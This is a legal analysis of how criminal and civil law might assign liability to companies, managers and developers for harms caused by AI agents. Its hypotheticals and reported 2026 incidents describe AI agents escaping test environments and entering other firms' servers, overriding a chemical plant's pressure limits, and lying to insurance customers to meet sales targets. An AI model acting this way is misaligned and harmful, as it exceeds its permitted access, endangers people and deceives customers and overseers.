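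Accepting recklessness as a sufficient mental state would make more people liable, but perhaps fewer than it seems. *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), an earlier article by Bo, argues that this lower standard would better capture the wrong done by people who knowingly accept a risk of killing civilians. But it concludes that most operators would not meet even that standard, because working with AI changes what they notice and understand.

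In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) quotes a press report in which a source said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the person was male. Someone working at that speed might never consider whether a target was a civilian. The senior officers who set the pace could have had a much clearer view of the risk, so a recklessness standard might suit them better than it suits the staff who approved the strikes.

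Two other obstacles concern the conduct element:

- **Failing to act.** The Rome Statute has no general rule that treats a failure to stop an attack like launching one, and its drafters deleted a proposed provision on omissions. Additional Protocol I does require countries to suppress grave breaches that result from a failure to perform a duty.
- **Attacking without distinction.** Neither treaty has a separate war crime for every attack that fails to distinguish between soldiers and civilians. International judges have sometimes treated such attacks as attacks directed against civilians, but this is a strained description of a weapon that nobody aimed at them.

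Bo expects prosecutors to rely increasingly on failures of supervision and on the risks people knew about. When she wrote in 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

### Commercial developers

Command responsibility applies to international crimes, such as genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. None of the three test cases involves one. The worker's death in DEATH has nothing to do with a war, and FRAUD and BREAK-IN are ordinary commercial and computer cases. The International Criminal Court Act 2001 adopts the rules in Article 28 for England and Wales, but only for crimes of this kind.

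Command responsibility does not normally apply to a commercial developer, even if an army buys its AI agent. According to Spadaro, the superior of a developer or programmer could be responsible only if the subordinate had committed a war crime. A prosecutor would have to connect the subordinate's work with both the crime and an armed conflict, which would be difficult if the work ended years before the war began.

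Civilian managers can also be liable as superiors. The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda convicted Alfred Musema, the director of a tea factory, partly as the superior of employees who took part in the 1994 genocide. A director of an AI company could face similar liability if the company's engineers knowingly helped an army to attack civilians. The director would have to know about the engineers' crimes or consciously disregard clear information about them, and would need effective control over the engineers, not just over the AI agent.

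A legislature could create a similar rule for ordinary crimes involving AI agents. One objection is that the military standard of fault suits commanders of trained and armed forces but would be too harsh for the manager of an insurance office. But a manager may be able to test and shut down an AI agent more easily than an officer can control a company of soldiers. The civilian standard in Article 28 would be a fairer model because it would spare managers who were merely careless. A separate US doctrine already makes responsible corporate officers liable for some regulatory offences.

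### Supervising the people who run AI agents

The people who run an AI agent are subordinates, whatever the agent's own legal status. Spadaro accepts that a commander must supervise them, and her account of that duty is also useful outside war. She says operators need training in how a weapon works, how it can fail and how to switch it off. The commander must understand the weapon well enough to judge whether the operators can use it lawfully, and may need to limit where and when they use it.

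The commander must also obtain reports on what the weapon has done. Spadaro argues that after a first unexpected attack on civilians, both the operator and the commander are on notice. If the operator then commits a war crime by using the weapon again, the commander may be responsible for failing to prevent it. Sometimes the only adequate measure is to keep the weapon out of service until someone has fixed it.

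A director at the chemical plant in DEATH could apply the same precautions. The night staff should know that the AI agent has overridden pressure limits, and should be able and allowed to shut it down even if that stops production. They should also report every override to someone with the power to take the agent out of service. If the director arranges none of this, command responsibility will not apply, but a jury may be more likely to find that the director was grossly negligent.

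The events at OpenAI show how Article 28's military and civilian standards would differ if applied to a company. Under the military standard, a court could ask whether the leaders who did not grasp the early warnings should have found out more. Under the civilian standard, those leaders would be at fault only if they had consciously disregarded clear information.

The *Bemba* appeal suggests that a court should not fault the repairs OpenAI made before it resumed testing merely because they failed. Buchan and Tsagourias read the appeal judgment as requiring judges to consider how serious the shortcomings were and whether the commander knew about them and could have corrected them. *Bemba* would do little to protect leaders who knew the repairs were inadequate and had the power to postpone the tests.

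## Liability of the company and its officers

A company can act only through people, so a court needs a rule, which lawyers call attribution, for deciding whose acts and states of mind count as the company's own. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The corporate criminal liability options paper* (2022) explains that English law starts from this point. American law does too, but the people whose acts and states of mind count are very different under the two systems.

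### Whose crimes count as the company's

US federal courts use a broad rule called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". A company is guilty of an employee's crime if the employee committed it within the scope of the job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* traces the rule to *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction because its traffic managers had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers.

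A company can be guilty of an employee's crime even if the employee disobeyed orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it contributed to a campaign to attract conventions to the city. His manager had told him not to make such threats, but the court upheld Hilton's conviction under competition law. The purchasing agent exceeded his instructions, as AI agents do when they overreach, but unlike them he was a person and could commit a crime.

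State law, which governs most homicides, is sometimes narrower. Under section 2.07 of the Model Penal Code, a company is guilty of many serious offences only if its board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated them.

English courts used to ask whether the offender was the company's "directing mind and will", which usually meant a board member. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a supermarket manager's failure to check a price did not count as Tesco's own because he was too junior. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), the test was almost impossible to meet in large organisations, where even a chief executive might not have enough authority.

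In December 2023 Parliament widened the rule to make companies liable for economic crimes, such as fraud and bribery, committed by their senior managers. On June 29, 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act extended this to every offence. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) calls the extension an extraordinary shift in the law that attracted few headlines.

A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of an organisation's activities. For the company to be liable this way, the manager must also have acted within their actual or apparent authority, but nobody needs to have authorised the crime itself. Osborne Clarke gives the example of a finance chief who lies about the company's finances. Such a person acts within their authority because making statements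 about those finances is part of the job.

| | US federal rule | English rule since June 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose crime counts | Any employee's | A senior manager's |
| Link with the job | Within the scope of employment | Within actual or apparent authority |
| Intent to benefit the company | Required, at least in part | Not required |
| Good compliance programme | No defence | No defence |

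Slaughter and May point out that, without a benefit requirement, a company could in theory be guilty of fraud because a senior manager stole from it. Prosecutors would probably not bring such a case. By July 2026, they had not brought any case under the 2023 version of the rule.

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) observes that both systems require a human being with a guilty mind. If no employee of the laboratory in BREAK-IN had the intent required for the crime of unauthorised access, there is no crime to attribute to the laboratory.

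The firm's liability for fraud can change if an employee is dishonest. Suppose an employee discovers that the AI agent is lying to customers and keeps it selling because sales are good. If the employee is the head of sales, the firm could be guilty of fraud in both countries. If the employee is a junior supervisor, the firm could still be guilty under the American rule, but not under section 250.

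In DEATH, the managers were doing their job and acting to benefit the operator when they put the AI agent into service to keep production up. If one of them is guilty of manslaughter, an American court should have little trouble convicting the operator too, though in some states a manager involved must be senior enough.

### When nobody knows enough

Suppose instead that the test team in DEATH saw the AI agent override the pressure limits, but the manager who put it into service never read their results and the directors never heard about them. The only people who knew about the danger did not make the decision to put the agent into service. Each person may have been careless, but it is hard to call any of them reckless. The warnings at OpenAI were also spread among several groups of staff.

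Some American courts have dealt with this by adding together what different employees knew, an approach called the collective knowledge theory. In its most common version, according to Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), a company is treated as knowing everything its employees know, even if no single employee knows all of it.

The theory is usually traced to *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a decision by the First Circuit, a federal appeal court. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer, James McDonough, visited the same branch 31 times and each time withdrew more than that in cash, using several cheques for less than $10,000 each. The bank did not report the withdrawals. Some employees knew about them, while others knew about the reporting rule.

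The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew, and the appeal court approved this instruction. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* explains that without this rule, a company could avoid liability by dividing its staff into units so that no individual knew all the facts.

A company that deliberately divides its staff so that no one person knows enough to be guilty is already close to wilful blindness, and a court could punish it as such. Combining employees' knowledge to establish what the company knew therefore makes the most difference when information fails to reach the right person by accident. Critics object that a company in that position is only careless, and that this approach turns carelessness into something more serious even though no employee knew all the relevant facts.

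To convict the bank, the prosecution also had to prove that it broke the rule wilfully. LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A* says the decision allowed proof of this through "flagrant organizational indifference". Such indifference seems a fairer basis for blame than shared knowledge, because a company can choose whether to set up a way for warnings to reach the people who need them. It would fit an operator with no procedure for passing on safety results. It fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI had a monitoring tool and its staff investigated the alerts and made repairs.

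Other courts have been wary of going further. In 2009, the appeal court in the US government's civil racketeering case against tobacco companies doubted that several employees' states of mind could add up to an intention to deceive. Mondaq bases its statement that a company's guilt depends on the intent of specific employees on that decision. Combining employees' knowledge makes more sense than combining their intentions. If one employee knows that an AI agent escapes and another knows that the next test begins on Monday, together they know that a test of an escaping agent begins on Monday. But if neither wants the agent to enter another company's servers, there is no intention to add up, and the theory does not help a prosecutor in BREAK-IN.

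English courts have refused to convict a company by adding together the failings of different people. In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers on shore had rejected the idea. The manslaughter case against the ferry company collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors could not prove that any one person senior enough to represent the company was guilty.

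### Treating an AI agent as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would change the rule for attributing acts to a company rather than search for a guilty human. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), he argues that companies answer for their employees because they control what employees do, benefit from it and are in the best position to correct it, and that the same reasons apply to their algorithms.

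*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes a test for when a company is liable for harm caused by an algorithm. An algorithm counts as employed if a company exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. If an employed algorithm causes criminal or civil harm, the company would be liable as if a human employee had caused it. Diamantis warns that some companies are already automating work to reduce their legal risk, which the present rules reward.

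If the law treated AI agents as employees, a company would be liable for an agent that exceeds its instructions to complete a task, just as it is liable for a human employee who disobeys orders while doing the job. This would make Paul Ohm's suggestion that senators read "OpenAI employee" in place of "AI agent" a rule of law.

British consumer law already has something similar, and it does not generally require a guilty mind. Knights' *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI in consumer-facing businesses* quotes the UK competition regulator telling firms that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's. Fines can reach 10% of global turnover. The firm in FRAUD could therefore face a very large penalty without proof that a human lied.

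One difficulty for the proposal in criminal law is that an employee has a state of mind. According to Slabe, Diamantis would let courts infer a culpable state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. That may work if the AI agent in FRAUD tells hundreds of customers the same profitable lie. It works less well for a single intrusion, and Slabe adds that investigating enough of an agent's behaviour to find a pattern can be complex and expensive.

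Slabe also objects that an attribution rule ignores a company's precautions, because it treats the company as having done what its employee did. Slabe adds that a prosecutor would still have to match an AI agent's behaviour to each element of an existing crime.

The objection about precautions is the most serious. If the operator in DEATH had tested its AI agent thoroughly, installed a sound backup and suffered an unforeseeable failure, it might still be guilty under Diamantis's test if a court inferred a guilty mind from what the agent did. American law already accepts this result for human employees, as in Hilton's case. But a human employee who commits a crime is culpable even if the employer is not. With an AI agent, there might be no culpable person.

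It may also be unclear who the employer is, because two companies can each have some control over the AI agent and benefit from it. In FRAUD, the developer trained the agent and earns money from it, while the insurance firm sets its targets and keeps the premiums. Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, later set out criteria for judging proposals of this kind and found that most available liability models fail them.

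### Officers with the power to prevent a violation

Convicting a company does not make its directors guilty. A director who orders or helps with a crime is guilty under ordinary criminal law. Under some American statutes, a senior officer can also be guilty of a regulatory offence without taking part in it or knowing about it. This is called the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Some of the drugs it shipped were mislabelled or below the required strength. The jury convicted him but not the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that Congress had put the burden on people with a responsible share in the business because customers could not protect themselves.

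John Park, the defendant in *United States v. Park* (1975), was president of Acme Markets, a food retailer with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He asked a vice president to deal with the problem, but inspectors found more signs on their next visit. Park was convicted and fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

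After *Park*, a prosecutor has to prove that:

- A violation occurred.
- The officer's position gave them the authority and responsibility to prevent it or promptly correct it.
- The officer failed to do so.

An officer can argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation. If they produce some evidence of this, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had the power to prevent it. Park could not avoid liability by asking a subordinate to fix the problem, partly because an earlier infestation at the company's Philadelphia warehouse had shown him that his system for keeping food clean was unreliable.

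The facts of *Park* closely resemble those of many AI incidents, in which a warning is followed by a delegated repair and a second failure. If Congress had made it an offence to let an AI agent leave a test environment, the director in charge of testing in BREAK-IN could be guilty after a second escape, even if an engineer had promised to fix the problem. The director would have a much better defence if the agent had escaped through a flaw that nobody could have found in time. It would not be enough that nobody could control the agent once the test was running, because the director had the power to postpone the test.

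Federal law has no offence of releasing an AI agent known to exceed its instructions, and the responsible corporate officer doctrine does not create one. The doctrine applies to regulatory offences that already require no guilty mind, mainly misdemeanours under food and drug law. Computer intrusion and fraud require a guilty mind, so an officer cannot be convicted of either on the basis of position alone.

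Courts also have constitutional reasons to keep the doctrine narrow. Mondaq cites decisions holding that due process generally forbids serious criminal punishment without some personal blameworthiness, and that a "responsible relation" to the wrongdoing cannot replace it. An Iowa court would accept liability for someone else's offence only where the penalty was slight, the conviction carried no damaging stigma and the defendant had at least been negligent. Even so, in 2016 an appeal court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives, Austin and Peter DeCoster, after their eggs gave people salmonella. The majority thought the two men had been negligent.

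British safety law requires more fault. Under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a director is guilty of the company's safety offence if the director consented to it, connived at it or caused it by neglect. In DEATH, a director who had seen the trial results could go to prison for up to two years without prosecutors having to prove manslaughter.

### Corporate manslaughter

The failed ferry prosecution was one of the cases that led Parliament to pass the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Under the Act, an organisation is guilty if the way its activities are managed or organised causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. The part played by senior management must be a substantial element of the breach.

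The company can be guilty even if no individual is. The jury can consider the whole organisation, including whether its attitudes or accepted practices encouraged people to ignore safety rules. Nobody has to determine what the AI agent intended, because the offence concerns how people organised the work.

This answers the problem of split knowledge in DEATH better than the collective knowledge theory does. If the test team's results never reached the manager, the prosecution does not have to pretend otherwise. It can argue that a competently run chemical plant would not have put an AI agent in charge of pressure vessels until somebody had read the results. If the directors had never set up such a check, that would be a failure by senior management. They would have a better defence if they had set one up and a junior employee had secretly bypassed it.

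The first company convicted under the act, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, was very small. In 2011 a court fined it £385,000 over the death of Alexander Wright, a young geologist killed when an unsupported pit collapsed on him. Large companies are harder to convict because their senior managers are usually further from the danger. In DEATH, however, the managers had the trial results.

The offence does not apply in BREAK-IN and FRAUD because nobody died. Nor would it cover a worker who survived the explosion with severe burns. Mondaq's *Regulating autonomous vehicles consultation considers new corporate criminal offences* reports that this limitation came up in a consultation on self-driving vehicles. General safety law covers some cases in which nobody dies. British employers commit an offence if they fail to protect workers as far as is reasonably practicable, whether or not anyone is hurt.

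### Failure to prevent fraud

Under section 199 of the UK's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, which took effect on September 1, 2025, a large organisation is guilty of an offence if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients, even if nobody senior knew about it. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. The penalty is a fine.

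An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. The firm in FRAUD may be too small for the offence to apply.

If the firm is large enough, the question is whether its AI agent can be an "associated person". The definition includes employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for the firm or on its behalf. A court must consider all the circumstances when deciding whether someone performs services. An AI agent that sells insurance does work that a human salesperson would otherwise do.

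But the associate must be a person, which in English statutes means a human being or an organisation, and "agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person who represents another. Parliament could change the definition in one sentence, but the offence still would not cover an AI agent, because the associate must also commit fraud. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) explains that the associate need not be prosecuted, but the prosecution must prove the associate's fraud, including the dishonesty, to the criminal standard.

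A human associate is therefore necessary. WilmerHale imagines a finance director who approves an AI-written announcement that a contract is complete, knowing that negotiations are still under way. The director expects to blame the AI if anyone complains. The AI's part in drafting the announcement would hardly matter, because the director knew the truth and the company published the statement.

FRAUD is a harder case than WilmerHale's because no one approves the messages. A prosecutor would need to identify an employee who knew enough about the lies to be dishonest in letting them continue. Section 199 applies even if that employee is junior, so it covers a supervisor whose guilt section 250 does not attribute to the firm. WilmerHale also cites research suggesting that people find it easier to be dishonest when they delegate, particularly when they give an AI system a goal instead of an explicit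 instruction to lie. Records of the sales targets and prompts might show whether that happened here.

If the prosecution found such an employee, the firm would have to defend its procedures. WilmerHale recommends that a human check external statements before release, and that firms keep their prompts and drafts and test their controls repeatedly. Having someone approve every line of a live chat would be impractical, but checking a daily sample and requiring approval for any claim about what a policy covers might be reasonable. The firm in FRAUD did neither, so its defence would be weak.

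### Slabe's proposed offence

Slabe wants to keep the structure of section 199 but remove the need for a human offender. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm.

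BREAK-IN shows why an offence of failing to prevent harm is attractive. The prosecution would not have to prove that anyone intended the intrusion, or that the AI agent's entry was the laboratory's own act. The trial would be about the laboratory's precautions, including its reasons for connecting the test to the internet and for continuing after the earlier escapes. A conviction would fairly describe what the laboratory did wrong, and a careful laboratory would have a defence.

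Much would depend on the threshold of harm the legislature set. Copied data might not qualify if the law covered only deaths, injuries and large financial losses, but a law that covered every loss could expose companies to prosecution for trivial mistakes.

Slabe's wording of the offence also needs to change, because it covers only those who both develop and deploy an AI agent. In FRAUD, the developer built and released the agent, so it appears to meet both conditions and might have to defend its precautions. The insurance firm only used the agent, so it would be outside the offence even though it set the sales target and read none of the messages. The plant operator in DEATH would also be outside the offence if it had bought its agent. Replacing "and" with "or" would solve this, though a court would then have to judge each company only by the precautions within its own power.

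### Florida's proposed penalties

On September 8, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products take part in crimes. MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026) quotes his argument that a chatbot cannot face charges but the corporation that designed and trained it can.

Under Florida's proposal, any company that owns, controls or distributes the product could be liable, including one with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* lists the penalties as heavy fines, payments to victims, supervision by a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's activities in Florida. Legislators will not consider the proposal before March 2027 unless the governor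 or legislative leaders call a special session.

Uthmeier's office did not release the full text of the proposal, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), so it is hard to judge whether it is fair. The most important missing detail is how much fault a company must have to be convicted. Without a fault requirement or a defence like Slabe's, an online store that merely distributed a chatbot could be guilty because one of its millions of users committed a crime. The proposal also grew out of cases of alleged misuse, so a legislature that wanted to cover overreach would have to define what it means for an AI agent to "participate" in a crime when no human is committing one.

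### The burden of proof

Slabe's offence requires a company to prove its own innocence, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that the prosecution must prove guilt. If a jury thought a laboratory's precautions were equally likely to be reasonable or unreasonable, it would have to convict, although it would have to acquit under the usual standard.

Slabe argues that the company should bear this burden of proof because it has the evidence. A prosecutor may not know what other test environments the laboratory considered, while the laboratory can produce its records. British safety law has long used the same arrangement. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that employers could be required to prove that better precautions were not reasonably practicable, partly because they had chosen to run a regulated business and did not face prison for the offence.

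An American court would probably allow the reversed burden of proof too. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let New York require a man accused of murder to prove he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, because the state had made this a defence and not part of the crime. However, Slabe concedes that the proposed offence is in substance negligence with the burden reversed, and defence lawyers would surely quote that.

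Under a compromise based on *Park*, the company would have to produce some evidence of its precautions, and the prosecutor would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were inadequate. The records would still come before the court. Convictions would be rarer, but a company would not be convicted merely because the evidence was evenly balanced.

### Who pays the fine

A company cannot go to prison, and its shareholders ultimately pay its fines. Many of them will be pension savers who had never heard of the test that went wrong. Slabe regards this as part of the purpose of convicting a company, since a conviction affects both shareholders with capital at risk and officers with careers and reputations to lose. The shareholders would also have shared in the profits from cutting corners. This argument is reasonable for a large investor with a board seat, but less so for someone who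 owns a few shares through a retirement fund.

A fine can also be too small to matter. The California utility PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started the Camp Fire. Its fine was about $3.5 million, the legal maximum.

Slabe therefore puts more weight on the other orders a court can make after a conviction. A court could order a company to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation and supervise its safety programme. These orders address the cause of the harm, but they may not prevent further harm. When the Camp Fire started, PG&E was already on probation for an earlier gas explosion that had killed eight people.

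### Whether companies would stop disclosing incidents

The public learned of the 2026 intrusions largely because companies investigated and reported them. In an analysis cited by Slabe, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluded that new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the attack on Hugging Face. A new crime might discourage companies from reporting future intrusions.

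Under English law, a company that reports its own fraud or bribery may be offered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it pays a penalty, reforms, and avoids a conviction if it keeps to the terms. Slaughter and May note that Parliament did not extend these agreements to most of the offences that section 250 now covers. A company that discovers a computer crime by a senior manager therefore has less reason to report it than one that discovers a fraud.

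Legislators could make reporting compulsory and allow such agreements for AI offences. They could also let a jury treat prompt disclosure as evidence of due diligence. Slabe's defence gives companies some reason to keep good records, because they would need those records at trial. But a company with incriminating records would still be tempted to stay silent, and a reporting duty is hard to enforce if the victim has not noticed anything.

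### Strict civil liability instead

The law professor Gabriel Weil would rely on damages. He compares developing the most advanced AI systems to keeping wild animals, whose owners must generally pay for the harm the animals cause, even if the owners were careful. Slabe, who is sympathetic to this approach, explains that it would require the developers involved in the 2026 incidents to compensate for any damage without proof of negligence.

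Strict civil liability has several advantages. Nobody would have to prove what a developer knew or which precautions were standard in the industry. Anthropic would owe compensation for its intrusions even if its staff had every reason to trust the firm that built the test environment. A developer would also have a reason to look for new safety measures that courts do not yet require as part of reasonable care, because preventing damage would save it money. And strict liability is easier to justify in civil law than in criminal law, because having to pay for damage does not brand a careful company as a criminal.

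Civil liability depends on victims who are willing to sue. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI and instead worked with it to repair the damage, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Damages also cannot deter a company from risking a disaster too large for it to ever pay for. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages in smaller cases where the company had also risked a catastrophe.

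The two approaches can operate together. In BREAK-IN, strict liability would make the laboratory pay for the clean-up even if it had been careful, while it would be guilty of an offence like Slabe's only if its precautions were poor. In DEATH, the worker's family would usually receive compensation under American workers' compensation laws without proving fault, but in return they generally could not sue the employer. Strict liability would mainly give them a claim against an outside developer, and would do little to punish the managers who had read the trial results.
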